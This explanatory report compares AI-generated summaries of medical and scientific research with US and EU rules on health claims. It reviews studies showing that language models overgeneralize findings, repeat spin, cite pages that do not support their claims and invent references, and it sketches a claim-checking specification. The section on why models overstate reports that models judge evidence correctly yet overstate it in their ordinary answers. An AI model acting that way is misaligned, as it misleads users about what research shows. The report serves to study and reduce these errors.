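Shoppers may not realize how strong the evidence for an unqualified claim has to be. In the FTC staff's review, average ratings for A-level claims in the FDA's mall experiment were only 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7. "FDA evaluated the evidence and gave it a B" sounds reassuring to someone who assumes that health claims are mostly sales talk.

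Readers may also think a grade rates the product when it rates the evidence. Some participants in Hooker and Teratanavat's *Dissecting Qualified Health Claims* (2008) made this mistake, although the report card helped them tell the levels of evidence apart. In the 2007 experiment, the FDA found that a B grade on a food raised people's estimate of how likely it was to prevent heart disease by 0.92 points, and a C grade raised it by 0.54. Disclaimers in words did not raise expectations, but only the D wordings significantly lowered them. Someone can believe that the evidence is limited and still expect the food to help.

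### How many readers a disclaimer leaves misled

Average ratings can hide a large group of misled readers. *Consumer Perceptions of Qualified Health Claims in Advertising* (Murphy, 2005) reports an FTC experiment in which 480 shoppers, 60 for each of eight texts, rated the certainty of the evidence from 1 to 7. Most of the texts were print advertisements. Murphy counted ratings as too high if they were above 4 for C-level evidence or above 3 for D-level evidence, and acknowledged that these cutoffs were somewhat arbitrary.

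| Text | Correct grade | Readers who rated the evidence too highly |
|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants: a box stating that most studies had found no benefit | C | About a third |
| Antioxidants: FDA letter grade | C | 40% |
| Antioxidants: "limited and not conclusive" | C | 47% |
| Lycopene: fact sheet with nothing to sell | D | 57% |
| Lycopene: "very limited and preliminary evidence suggests" | D | 68% |
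| Lycopene: "emerging science suggests" | D | 72% |

All of these figures are above the 22% that the FTC has accepted as enough to make an advertisement deceptive. The bluntest disclaimer misled the fewest people, but about another third of those who saw it underrated the evidence, and only 28% gave a rating that fitted a C.

When Murphy's interviewers asked for the main point of the antioxidant advertisements, most shoppers left out the qualifying words, but more than 80% mentioned them when asked why they had chosen their rating. They had read the same warning and disagreed about how much it mattered. Some already thought highly of antioxidants. Among people who saw an advertisement with no health claim, 32% personally believed the evidence was stronger than it was, about the same as among those who saw the boxed disclaimer. So the advertisement with the disclaimer may have done little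 to change beliefs, though the legal test is what it conveys.

The fact sheet is the closest of these texts to an AI research summary. It advertised nothing, used plain language and ended by explaining that long-term trials were still needed. It also stated that "we do not know whether there is any benefit from taking lycopene supplements." More than half of its readers still overrated the evidence. The order of its contents may partly explain this, because it opened with studies in which people who ate many tomatoes had fewer heart attacks. A reader could remember that encouraging result and treat the rest as scientific caution.

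### The FTC's rules for qualifying a claim

In its 2022 guidance, the FTC is much less hopeful about disclaimers than the courts have been. The law firm Cooley reports that the agency rejects "may," "helps," "promising," "preliminary," "initial" and "pilot" as adequate ways to qualify a claim about emerging science, and considers such claims "very difficult" to qualify for a general audience. The law firm Venable (2022) notes that the agency distrusts words such as "promising" and "pilot" because consumers are likely to take them as positive attributes of the product. "Preliminary" can suggest a breakthrough that has just happened.

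This is a change from 2006, when FTC staff suggested "promising evidence indicates" as possible wording for a B-level claim, though they had not tested it. It is also in some tension with the FDA's standard phrase for D-level claims, which includes "preliminary." The FDA's phrase also includes a statement that there is little evidence, which probably does most to qualify the claim.

A disclosure must also be easy to notice and understand. The guidance calls for "unavoidable" disclosures on social media and notes that "hyperlinks are avoidable." Nothing else in the advertisement may contradict or weaken the disclosure, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide*. A company therefore cannot make a bold claim and take it back in a footnote. FTC staff suggested in 2006 that people may have disagreed so widely about the boxed disclaimer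 because it contradicted the advertisement. The advertisement promised a benefit, while the box denied that most studies had found one, so readers had to decide which to believe.

The final test is the net impression. McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance* explains that a disclosure is probably inadequate if a significant minority of consumers are still misled, and that the advertiser must make sure consumers understand how much support the claim has and any contrary evidence. If it cannot, it must change the disclosure or drop the claim. By Murphy's figures, most of the tested disclaimers would fail.

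### Notices and hedges in AI answers

These experiments tested labels and advertisements, and people may read a chatbot's answer differently. They have usually asked for it, they can ask a follow-up question, and they may trust it more because it isn't meant to sell them anything. That trust could make them take a stated limit more seriously or accept the main claim more readily. The fact sheet suggests that removing the sales pitch is not enough by itself to make readers take stated limits seriously.

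A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is the same below every answer, so readers cannot use it to identify a weak sentence. Someone who reads "X lowers blood pressure in older adults" above the notice learns nothing about the missed primary outcome or the seven other subgroups. The notice may still encourage people to check important answers, but it does not qualify this claim in the way the FTC requires. It also suggests errors the model has not made here, such as inventing a number or misreading the table.

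Hedging every sentence would have a similar effect. If a model writes "may" about both X and an established blood pressure drug, the reader cannot tell which has stronger evidence. Too much caution can also lead readers to underrate evidence. In Murphy's experiment, about half the people who saw a Planters advertisement underrated the B-level evidence for nuts after reading that science "suggests but does not prove" a benefit.

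A confidence label such as "moderate confidence" is ambiguous, even though it looks informative. It could refer to whether the summary reports the paper correctly (faithfulness) or whether the treatment works (substantiation). For the trial of X, confidence could be high on the first and low on the second. The letter-grade experiments also suggest that a label like "moderate evidence" might make some readers more confident than no label would. A developer would need to test such labels on readers before relying on them.

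The results suggest stating a claim's limits in the same sentence as the claim, as facts about the study. People were least likely to think green tea worked when the wording gave the number of studies and described their quality. Such facts are also easier to check than a word such as "promising."

### Three ways to rewrite the summary of X

The first correction adds "may" to the claim, giving "X may lower blood pressure in older adults." This is literally true, since the trial did not rule out an effect, but one could say the same of almost any harmless substance. The FTC would not accept "may" as a qualification. A reader would probably still conclude that a study had found a benefit.

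A second version adds a disclaimer like the FDA's: "X lowers blood pressure in older adults, but the evidence is limited and not conclusive." This is better because it mentions the evidence, but it still states the effect as a fact before partly withdrawing it. Nearly half of Murphy's readers overrated the evidence after seeing similar words. The disclaimer also gives the wrong reason for doubt. "Limited" suggests that there is a little good evidence and more would help, but the planned test found no clear effect.

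The third version starts with the main result: "In a 12-week trial of 120 adults, X did not lower blood pressure significantly more than a placebo. The drop was larger in the 44 people over 60, but the researchers checked eight subgroups after seeing the results, so this may be chance." The word "may" is specific here because the sentence gives the reason for doubt. The summary describes the trial accurately and makes no general claim that X works. Some readers would still remember only the larger drop, as the fact sheet's readers may have remembered the tomatoes. If the user had not asked about older people, the model could reduce that risk by leaving out the summary's second sentence.

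## How AI summaries overstate research, and how often

Researchers have measured how often language models write overstated claims like the invented example "X lowers blood pressure in older adults." In the largest count, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Others have since tested newer models for related faults, such as citing a paper for something it does not show.

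### Counting broad conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Two experts read every text and recorded whether it contained a "generalized" conclusion. A third expert, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

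A conclusion counted as generalized if it had any of three features. One was a generic claim, which describes a whole category without any quantity. In one trial, patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis developed more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin, another anticlotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 70B generated the conclusion that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, omitting the 90-day period and the restriction to osteoarthritis patients.

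A change from past to present tense also counted as an overstatement. Researchers reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

The last feature is advice. One team wrote that its results supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients, particularly men. Shifts to advice were the rarest change. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts, the coders found 5 of them, compared with 51 shifts to a generic claim and 41 to the present tense.

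The next table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. The last column gives the results when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized conclusions, simple prompt | Generalized conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
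| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline range of 26% to 73% is how far DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 exceeded the original 20%. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed only 3, so random errors cannot explain the imbalance.

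Asking for accuracy made most models generalize more. Across all the abstract summaries, the request nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, p = 0.02), though this result only just passes the study's corrected threshold of 0.025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with the accuracy prompt, but the increases for DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o were large. A user who asks for accuracy may also trust the answer more.

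Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. Odds are not probabilities, so the common description "nearly five times as likely" is inaccurate. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI figure at about 55%, less than three times as high.

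### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models, the newest of which dated from early 2025. Academic testing often lags in this way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited more than 18,000 papers that evaluate AI and found that papers from 2026 still tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 most often. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably get the same errors. But Grawitch used a single article and called the test anecdotal.

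The 2026 studies show that current models still claim more than their sources support. Singha Roy and colleagues found this in all seven systems they tested, and two studies from November 2026 found related errors. The 2026 studies do not repeat the earlier coding of tense, generic claims and advice, so they cannot show whether those rates have fallen.

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied a given question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers that the systems could not find, so the right answer was no. The systems sometimes described an older paper as answering the question almost completely. In 34 of 43 such cases, an independent check found that the paper differed from the question in at least two core parts, such as the method or the outcome.

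The systems could usually recognize these errors. When Zyskind had them check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume," the name of a weather pattern. Human reviewers had already found that 18 articles discussed it substantially and 84 only mentioned it in passing. The tools, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, identified all 18 but classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Despite these errors, two experts who did not know which tool had written which text found the tools' syntheses of the literature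 largely accurate, though short on insight.

### Spin that passes into the summary

Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness, so their figures leave out overstatements that a model copied from the abstract. To study this problem, Yun and colleagues gave 22 models two abstracts for each of 30 cancer trials whose primary outcomes were not significant, one with spin and one without. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than 0.71 points, the average increase among cancer experts in an earlier experiment.

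When three models rated the plain-language summaries that the 22 models had written, they scored those based on spun abstracts 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit. These figures probably exaggerate the effect on patients, because spin had swayed the rating models more than it swayed the experts. The scores also depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it.

Many of the models could spot spin when asked. Average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even for models that scored above 80%, spin generally changed their ratings more than it had changed the experts'. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.

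### Citations that do not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Web search has made models much better at citing sources that exist, but has helped much less with citing sources that support the claim.

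Without search, models still invent papers. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi turned search off and asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Of these references, 55% contained an error and 28% did not exist. The share of invented references ranged from 8% for DeepSeek to 50% for Grok.

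According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, an early version of GPT-4 stopped giving invalid links when it searched the web before answering, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later tested seven models on 800 medical questions and found that 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. These figures are higher than the 30% partly because one unsupported statement makes a whole answer fail. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, but nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

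More recent models have the same weakness. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports on general topics. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

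Some of these failures may come from the scoring. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, possibly including some it was not meant to cover. An AI judge also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. An unsupported claim is not always an overstatement, since it may be true and well established but missing from the cited page.

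### Combining many studies

The FTC requires an advertiser to weigh all the relevant research, so the advertiser must first find it. In a search test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used only the open web and found 42 of the 102 Spanish plume articles. It found 82 after one of the researchers logged in to a university library. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, went from 15 to 79. A model without a subscription may therefore give a confident account of less than half the literature.

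In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the studies on a medical question and draw the right conclusion from them. They compared the models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the relevant studies on a question. They hid these reviews from the models and broke each conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of a model's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. If the review supports six of a model's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the model includes. F1 combines the two scores and is high only when both are.

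The best of the eight systems had an F1 of only 0.337. Consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview scored between 0.361 and 0.522, even though the researchers had not hidden the reviews from them. But a low score does not necessarily mean a conclusion is wrong, because precision also falls when a system states a correct fact that Cochrane did not mention. The test is also hard to score. Two doctors who checked the facts for precision agreed only 69% of the time.

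A summary that omits limitations would have lower recall, because Cochrane's conclusions include how certain the evidence is. But omitting a result also lowers recall, so the score does not measure how often models omit limitations.

### How readers interpret a general statement

A broad sentence matters less if readers add the limits themselves. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters and four colleagues found that scientists do this more than the public does. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 100 sets of responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Each conclusion appeared as a generic claim ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge.

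Participants rated on a five-point scale how widely each conclusion applied. For generic claims, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 higher and DeepSeek's 0.53 higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated the credibility of generic claims more than one point higher than laypeople did. A scientist who writes "statins reduce" may expect readers to infer limits on the claim that most of them will not infer.

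Across all groups combined, putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered its perceived breadth by 0.36 points and slightly raised its credibility. Hedges such as "might" also made conclusions seem narrower, but less credible.

The researchers then asked for the best way to report a significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose "XYZ is an effective treatment," whereas ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment," and so did DeepSeek.

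### How often people exaggerate

Human writers overstate research too. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals that Peters and Chin-Yee examined, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that did not confirm their hypothesis. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports spin in 25 of 71 trials in this blood cancer. Most of the spin was optimistic language, but reports of six trials emphasized a subgroup. *Science or advocacy?* finds that policy recommendations became more common in the abstracts of population health papers between 1990 and 2024.

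University press offices exaggerated research long before chatbots. In a 2014 study in the BMJ, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described. They found exaggerated advice in 40% of the releases, exaggerated claims of cause and effect in 33%, and exaggerated inferences from animals to people in 36%. News stories tended to follow the press release. When a release contained exaggerated advice, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not.

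These percentages can't be compared directly with the AI figures because each team defined exaggeration differently. The only direct comparison was between chatbot summaries and those in NEJM Journal Watch, which specialists write for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers might have done worse.

### Whether a broad summary is an error

Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee may have counted ordinary summarizing as error. Abstracts, especially in top medical journals, are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to explain what a result means.

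Some of the published examples support this objection. One study's abstract reported that obesity surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated with." The coders counted the change of tense as an overgeneralization, but it would mislead few readers.

Brevity explains little of the pattern, however. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" saves one letter. The writers at NEJM Journal Watch also had to be brief, yet they stayed close to the articles.

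Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the acceptable amount of compression depends on what the reader will do with the summary. Someone deciding whether to open a paper may need only the direction of the result, while a doctor writing a guideline needs the dose, the duration and the type of patient. They predict problems when a summary written for the first purpose is reused for the second, but nobody has yet followed AI summaries from one use to another.

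They also raise an objection to their own view, that many people would read nothing at all without AI summaries. They also cite a study in which ten physicians rated the best models' summaries of clinical texts as equal to experts' summaries in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

A substantiation standard allows a broad sentence if the whole body of evidence supports it. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is generic and in the present tense, but many large trials support it. Peters and Chin-Yee's rates therefore include some claims that a regulator would accept. The rates also leave out unsupported claims that a model copied from an abstract, so the true rate of unsubstantiated claims could be higher or lower than the rates they report.

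### Why models overstate

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may learn from human writing to overstate findings. This is plausible, since so many scientists overstate theirs, but nobody has shown it directly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a way to test the related idea that models learn the literature's bias towards positive results. Researchers would give models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and see whether they overestimate the chance of success. The paper does not report that this test has been run.

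The human writing that models learn from cannot fully explain why their summaries overstate research. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters points out that models broadened conclusions even when the original text was restrained. Generalized conclusions also appeared in 31% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's, although the two models learned from broadly similar text.

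Training on human ratings could explain some of the difference. If raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, a model will learn to write them. ChatGPT-5's preference for "XYZ is an effective treatment" fits this theory, as does its explanation that hedging "can dilute the message," but a model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most other new models, but it differed from them in many ways. A better test would compare the same model before and after training on ratings.

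Some overgeneralization also comes from randomness in how a model chooses words, because the broad wording is not always the most likely one. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words, lowered the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

There is better evidence that the problem often arises when a model writes its answer, even if it can judge the evidence correctly. When Zyskind required a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Zyskind then gave 22 models the same papers. The more capable models judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

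Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of unclear answers fell from 61% to 33%, so the similar paper seems to have led the models to overstate what was known. Zyskind also built answers from a template that stated the model's separate judgment first and then used the model's own checks of the cited papers. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Asking models to begin with their judgment helped much less, because they then overstated the earlier work anyway. These tests concern whether research is new, so the results may not fully apply to medical summaries.

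### Matching the errors to legal categories

Most of the measured errors resemble something that regulators already object to, often an item on the FDA's list of misleading drug claims.

| Measured error | Source | Closest legal category |
|---|---|---|
| A result in certain patients becomes a generic claim | Peters and Chin-Yee | Suggesting that a drug works in more patients or conditions than shown (FDA) |
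| A past result becomes a present fact | Peters and Chin-Yee | Presenting a study as more general experience than it is (FDA) |
| A finding becomes advice | Peters and Chin-Yee | Implied claim that the treatment works (FTC) |
| A summary repeats the spin in an abstract | Yun and colleagues | Relying on favorable findings that the study does not soundly support (FDA) |
| A cited page does not support the claim | Onweller and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Citing a source that does not support the claim (FDA) |
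| An answer exaggerates what an earlier paper covered | Zyskind | Establishment claim that goes beyond the research (FTC) |
| A conclusion leaves out important findings or caveats | Jung and colleagues | Failing to reveal material facts (FDA) |
| A passing mention counts as a substantial discussion | Al Kalbani and colleagues | Using a source out of context (FDA), a loose match |
| A reference does not exist | Seifi and Seyfi | False establishment claim (FTC), but no specific rule |

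The drafters of these rules were thinking of companies that misused real studies. An invented reference in an advertisement would also be deceptive, but a company would gain little by citing a paper that anyone could discover doesn't exist. A model can invent a reference, with plausible authors and a journal, without any motive.

The rules were also not designed for a speaker that answers one question correctly and contradicts that answer in the next. If a company's files showed that its scientists had rejected a claim, a regulator could use those files as evidence against an advertisement that made it. A model may make a claim that it would reject if asked to check it, but usually nobody asks, so there is no such record. The wording can also change each time, so two people who ask about the same trial may receive different claims, only one of which the evidence supports.

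## Turning the legal rules into a testable specification for AI

A specification is a list of requirements precise enough for different testers to reach the same verdict. The FTC, the FDA and the European Union all compare a claim with the evidence for it, so a developer could combine their rules into a check that a program runs on each draft sentence before the user sees it. The program would extract the sentence's claims, find the evidence for them, grade that evidence and compare it with the claims. It would then pass, narrow or withhold the sentence. Current models do parts of this well. They have the most trouble grading evidence, which human experts also struggle to do consistently.

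### Extracting the claims

This step uses the FTC's rule that a text needs evidence for whatever reasonable readers take from it. The sentence "X lowers blood pressure in older adults" states that X causes blood pressure to fall in older people. If it answers a question about a trial, it also implies that the trial established this. Many readers will also assume that the fall is large enough to matter to their health.

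Language models are good at listing stated claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Of these, 409 matched the answer and 397 made sense without further context. The model had missed three others.

Testers can still score the same text differently, because a factuality score depends on how many claims a program divides the text into, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Suppose a summary reads "In a 12-week, placebo-controlled trial of 120 adults, X lowered blood pressure in older people." One program might extract four claims (the length, the placebo, the number of participants and the effect), find three of them correct and score the summary 75%. Another might treat the sentence as one claim and score it zero. A specification should therefore fail a summary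 for any overstated claim, however many correct details surround it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adds that if a program omits or distorts claims when extracting them, the final verdict may be misleading.

Implied claims take more judgment, as the disagreement among FTC officials over POM's advertisements showed. A developer could reduce such disagreement, though perhaps not eliminate it, by asking every tester the same questions, such as whether the sentence implies that research has proved the effect or that the reader should act on it.

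### Finding the evidence

How much the checker must read depends on the claim. The full paper may be enough for a sentence about one trial. But the model's sentence is about X in general, so under both the FTC and EU rules, the checker would have to consider all the relevant research, including unfavorable studies.

SmoothScore, the program that Singha Roy and colleagues built to measure overstatement, searches for unfavorable evidence. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent looks through the cited documents for support, while a second looks for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The program then groups the passages by topic so that a judge model can compare the supporting and unfavorable evidence on each topic. But the agents read only the documents that the report cites, so SmoothScore would miss a large negative trial that the report left out.

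A search on X should find the missed primary outcome, the result in 44 people over 60 and the seven other subgroups. The other subgroups could be the hardest to find, since an abstract may mention only the one with a good result. The checker would need the full paper and ideally the trial's registration, a public record of what the researchers planned to measure. Models often don't read this deeply by default. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search opened only 2% of the pages it cited.

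The developer also has to decide which studies are relevant, including whether to count a trial of a different dose, and when the program should stop searching. In the running example, suppose the search finds no other trial of X.

### Grading the evidence

Most of the grading criteria come from the FTC's guidance. The trial of X meets several of them, but its primary outcome was not significant. The finding in people over 60 came from the kind of after-the-fact search that the FDA's list of misleading claims covers, and it is not significant after correction for the eight comparisons.

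The 34% chance of at least one false positive in eight subgroups assumes that the tests are independent. Real subgroups overlap, since a participant can be both over 60 and female, so the true chance is somewhat lower, though it can't fall below the 5% chance for a single test. A program can do this arithmetic without error, given the number of subgroups the researchers examined. The result would rate "insufficient" at best on EFSA's scale.

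Judging whether researchers conducted a trial well is harder. Cochrane's reviewers use a tool called RoB 2 to rate the risk that flaws in a trial distorted its result. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 had an overall kappa of only 0.16. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For separate parts of the tool, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

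Models do better with explicit criteria. According to *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, they exceeded 85% accuracy with a checklist that relies on finding statements in the paper, but another study of RoB 2 found accuracy as low as 57% for some judgments. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* reports about 75% accuracy against Cochrane's RoB 2 ratings, based on only 29 trials. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes three studies in which agreement between a model and human reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.16, 0.24 and 0.43.

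These scores are low, but human reviewers also disagree with each other, which limits how high a model can score. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with human reviewers more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. Scores also depend on which reviewers the model is compared with. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models rated whether researchers had reported results selectively, the part of RoB 2 most relevant to X. Their ratings matched Cochrane's 73.8% of the time and those of another set of reviewers 93.8% of the time.

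A checker should grade the studies themselves rather than ask a model to judge the strength of the evidence from the claim alone. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. Shown only the claim, they did no better than chance at placing the strength of its evidence on a four-level scale. A simple statistical program that used the models' internal activity did somewhat better, but it relied mostly on the wording of the claims and did not carry over to new topics. Most of the reference grades came from automated ratings of single trials, so errors in those ratings may explain some of the poor result.

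The program should also quote the passage behind each part of its grade. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that models gave medical guidelines higher quality scores than human appraisers did, and tended to claim that a guideline met a criterion when the document left out the details. If the paper on X does not mention how many subgroups the researchers examined, the program should record the number as unknown, not assume there was only one. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) used a prompt that makes grades easier to audit by requiring the model to record each article's study design, and its level of evidence from a fixed table, before answering.

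### Comparing the claim with the evidence

In a simple version of the comparison, the checker gives the claim a level, C(d), on each of five dimensions: causation, population, outcome, size of effect and certainty. It also records E(d), the highest level the evidence supports on that dimension. The claim is overstated if C(d) > E(d) on any dimension. The next table applies this rule to "X lowers blood pressure in older adults."

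| Dimension | Levels | Claim | Evidence | Closest legal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 0 no link, 1 association, 2 cause | 2 | 2 | FTC on observational studies |
| Population | 1 the participants, 2 similar people, 3 a whole category | 3 | 1 | FDA on claims that cover too many patients |
| Outcome | 1 what researchers measured, 2 a related measure, 3 a health benefit such as fewer strokes | 1 | 1 | FTC on matching the outcome tested |
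| Size | 0 no clear effect, 1 some effect, 2 enough to matter to patients | 2 (implied) | 0 | FTC and FDA on clinical significance |
| Certainty | 0 exploratory, 1 one sound trial, 2 established | 2 | 0 | FTC on establishment claims |

The sentence is overstated on population, size and certainty. It passes on causation because random assignment allows a trial to show cause and effect. This trial found no clear effect, which counts against the sentence under size and certainty rather than under causation.

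Assigning the levels still takes judgment. One tester might allow the trial a 2 for population, reasoning that other people over 60 resemble the 44 participants. A strict tester might object that the researchers judged X by systolic pressure alone. Neither choice would change the verdict on this sentence, but either could decide a closer case.

The numbers also oversimplify population and outcome, which can't really be ranked from narrow to broad. A trial in adults doesn't support a claim about teenagers, although teenagers are not a broader group than adults. For these two dimensions, the checker should test whether the evidence covers what the claim describes. A fuller version would add the product and the dose, which EU records already specify for authorized claims.

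Many programs that verify claims make fewer distinctions than this. The models in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) received a claim with five relevant sentences and had to answer "Support," "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence." They were instructed to watch for numbers, experimental conditions and qualifying words. If the five sentences included the result in people over 60 but not the number of subgroups, a model could reasonably answer "Support" for X. Work on exaggeration often covers only one dimension. For example, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes research that compares how strongly a press release and the matching abstract claim causation.

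When a test supplies the right evidence, the best systems are very accurate. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system entered in a contest for checking scientific claims. It scored 96.2% on practice data after its developers added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and it came first or tied for first in all four official categories. But the contest's claims come in pairs, and the system used the pairing to work out its answers, which isn't possible with the sentences in a summary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a harder test in which models that judge other models' work scored below 55% and were weakest at verifying evidence.

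Some researchers have given their judge models a separate label for overstatement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one of them had accepted, which the researchers attribute to its stricter reading of "overstated." SmoothScore grades overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. Two people who used its rules to score the same 73 claims gave identical scores 58% of the time and scores within one point 96% of the time. The judge model matched one of them exactly on 56% of claims, close to the rate at which the two people matched each other. These rates leave plenty of room for dispute about borderline sentences.

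### Passing, narrowing or withholding the sentence

If the claim passes on every dimension, the model can use the sentence as written. If it fails on any, the checker weakens the claim to match the evidence. If the weaker claim is no longer useful, the model should leave the sentence out.

The regimes differ most at this step. EU law prohibits every health claim that is not on its approved list, however carefully worded. The FTC allows a company to qualify a claim if readers understand the limits. Under FDA rules, leaving out an important fact can make an accurate statement misleading.

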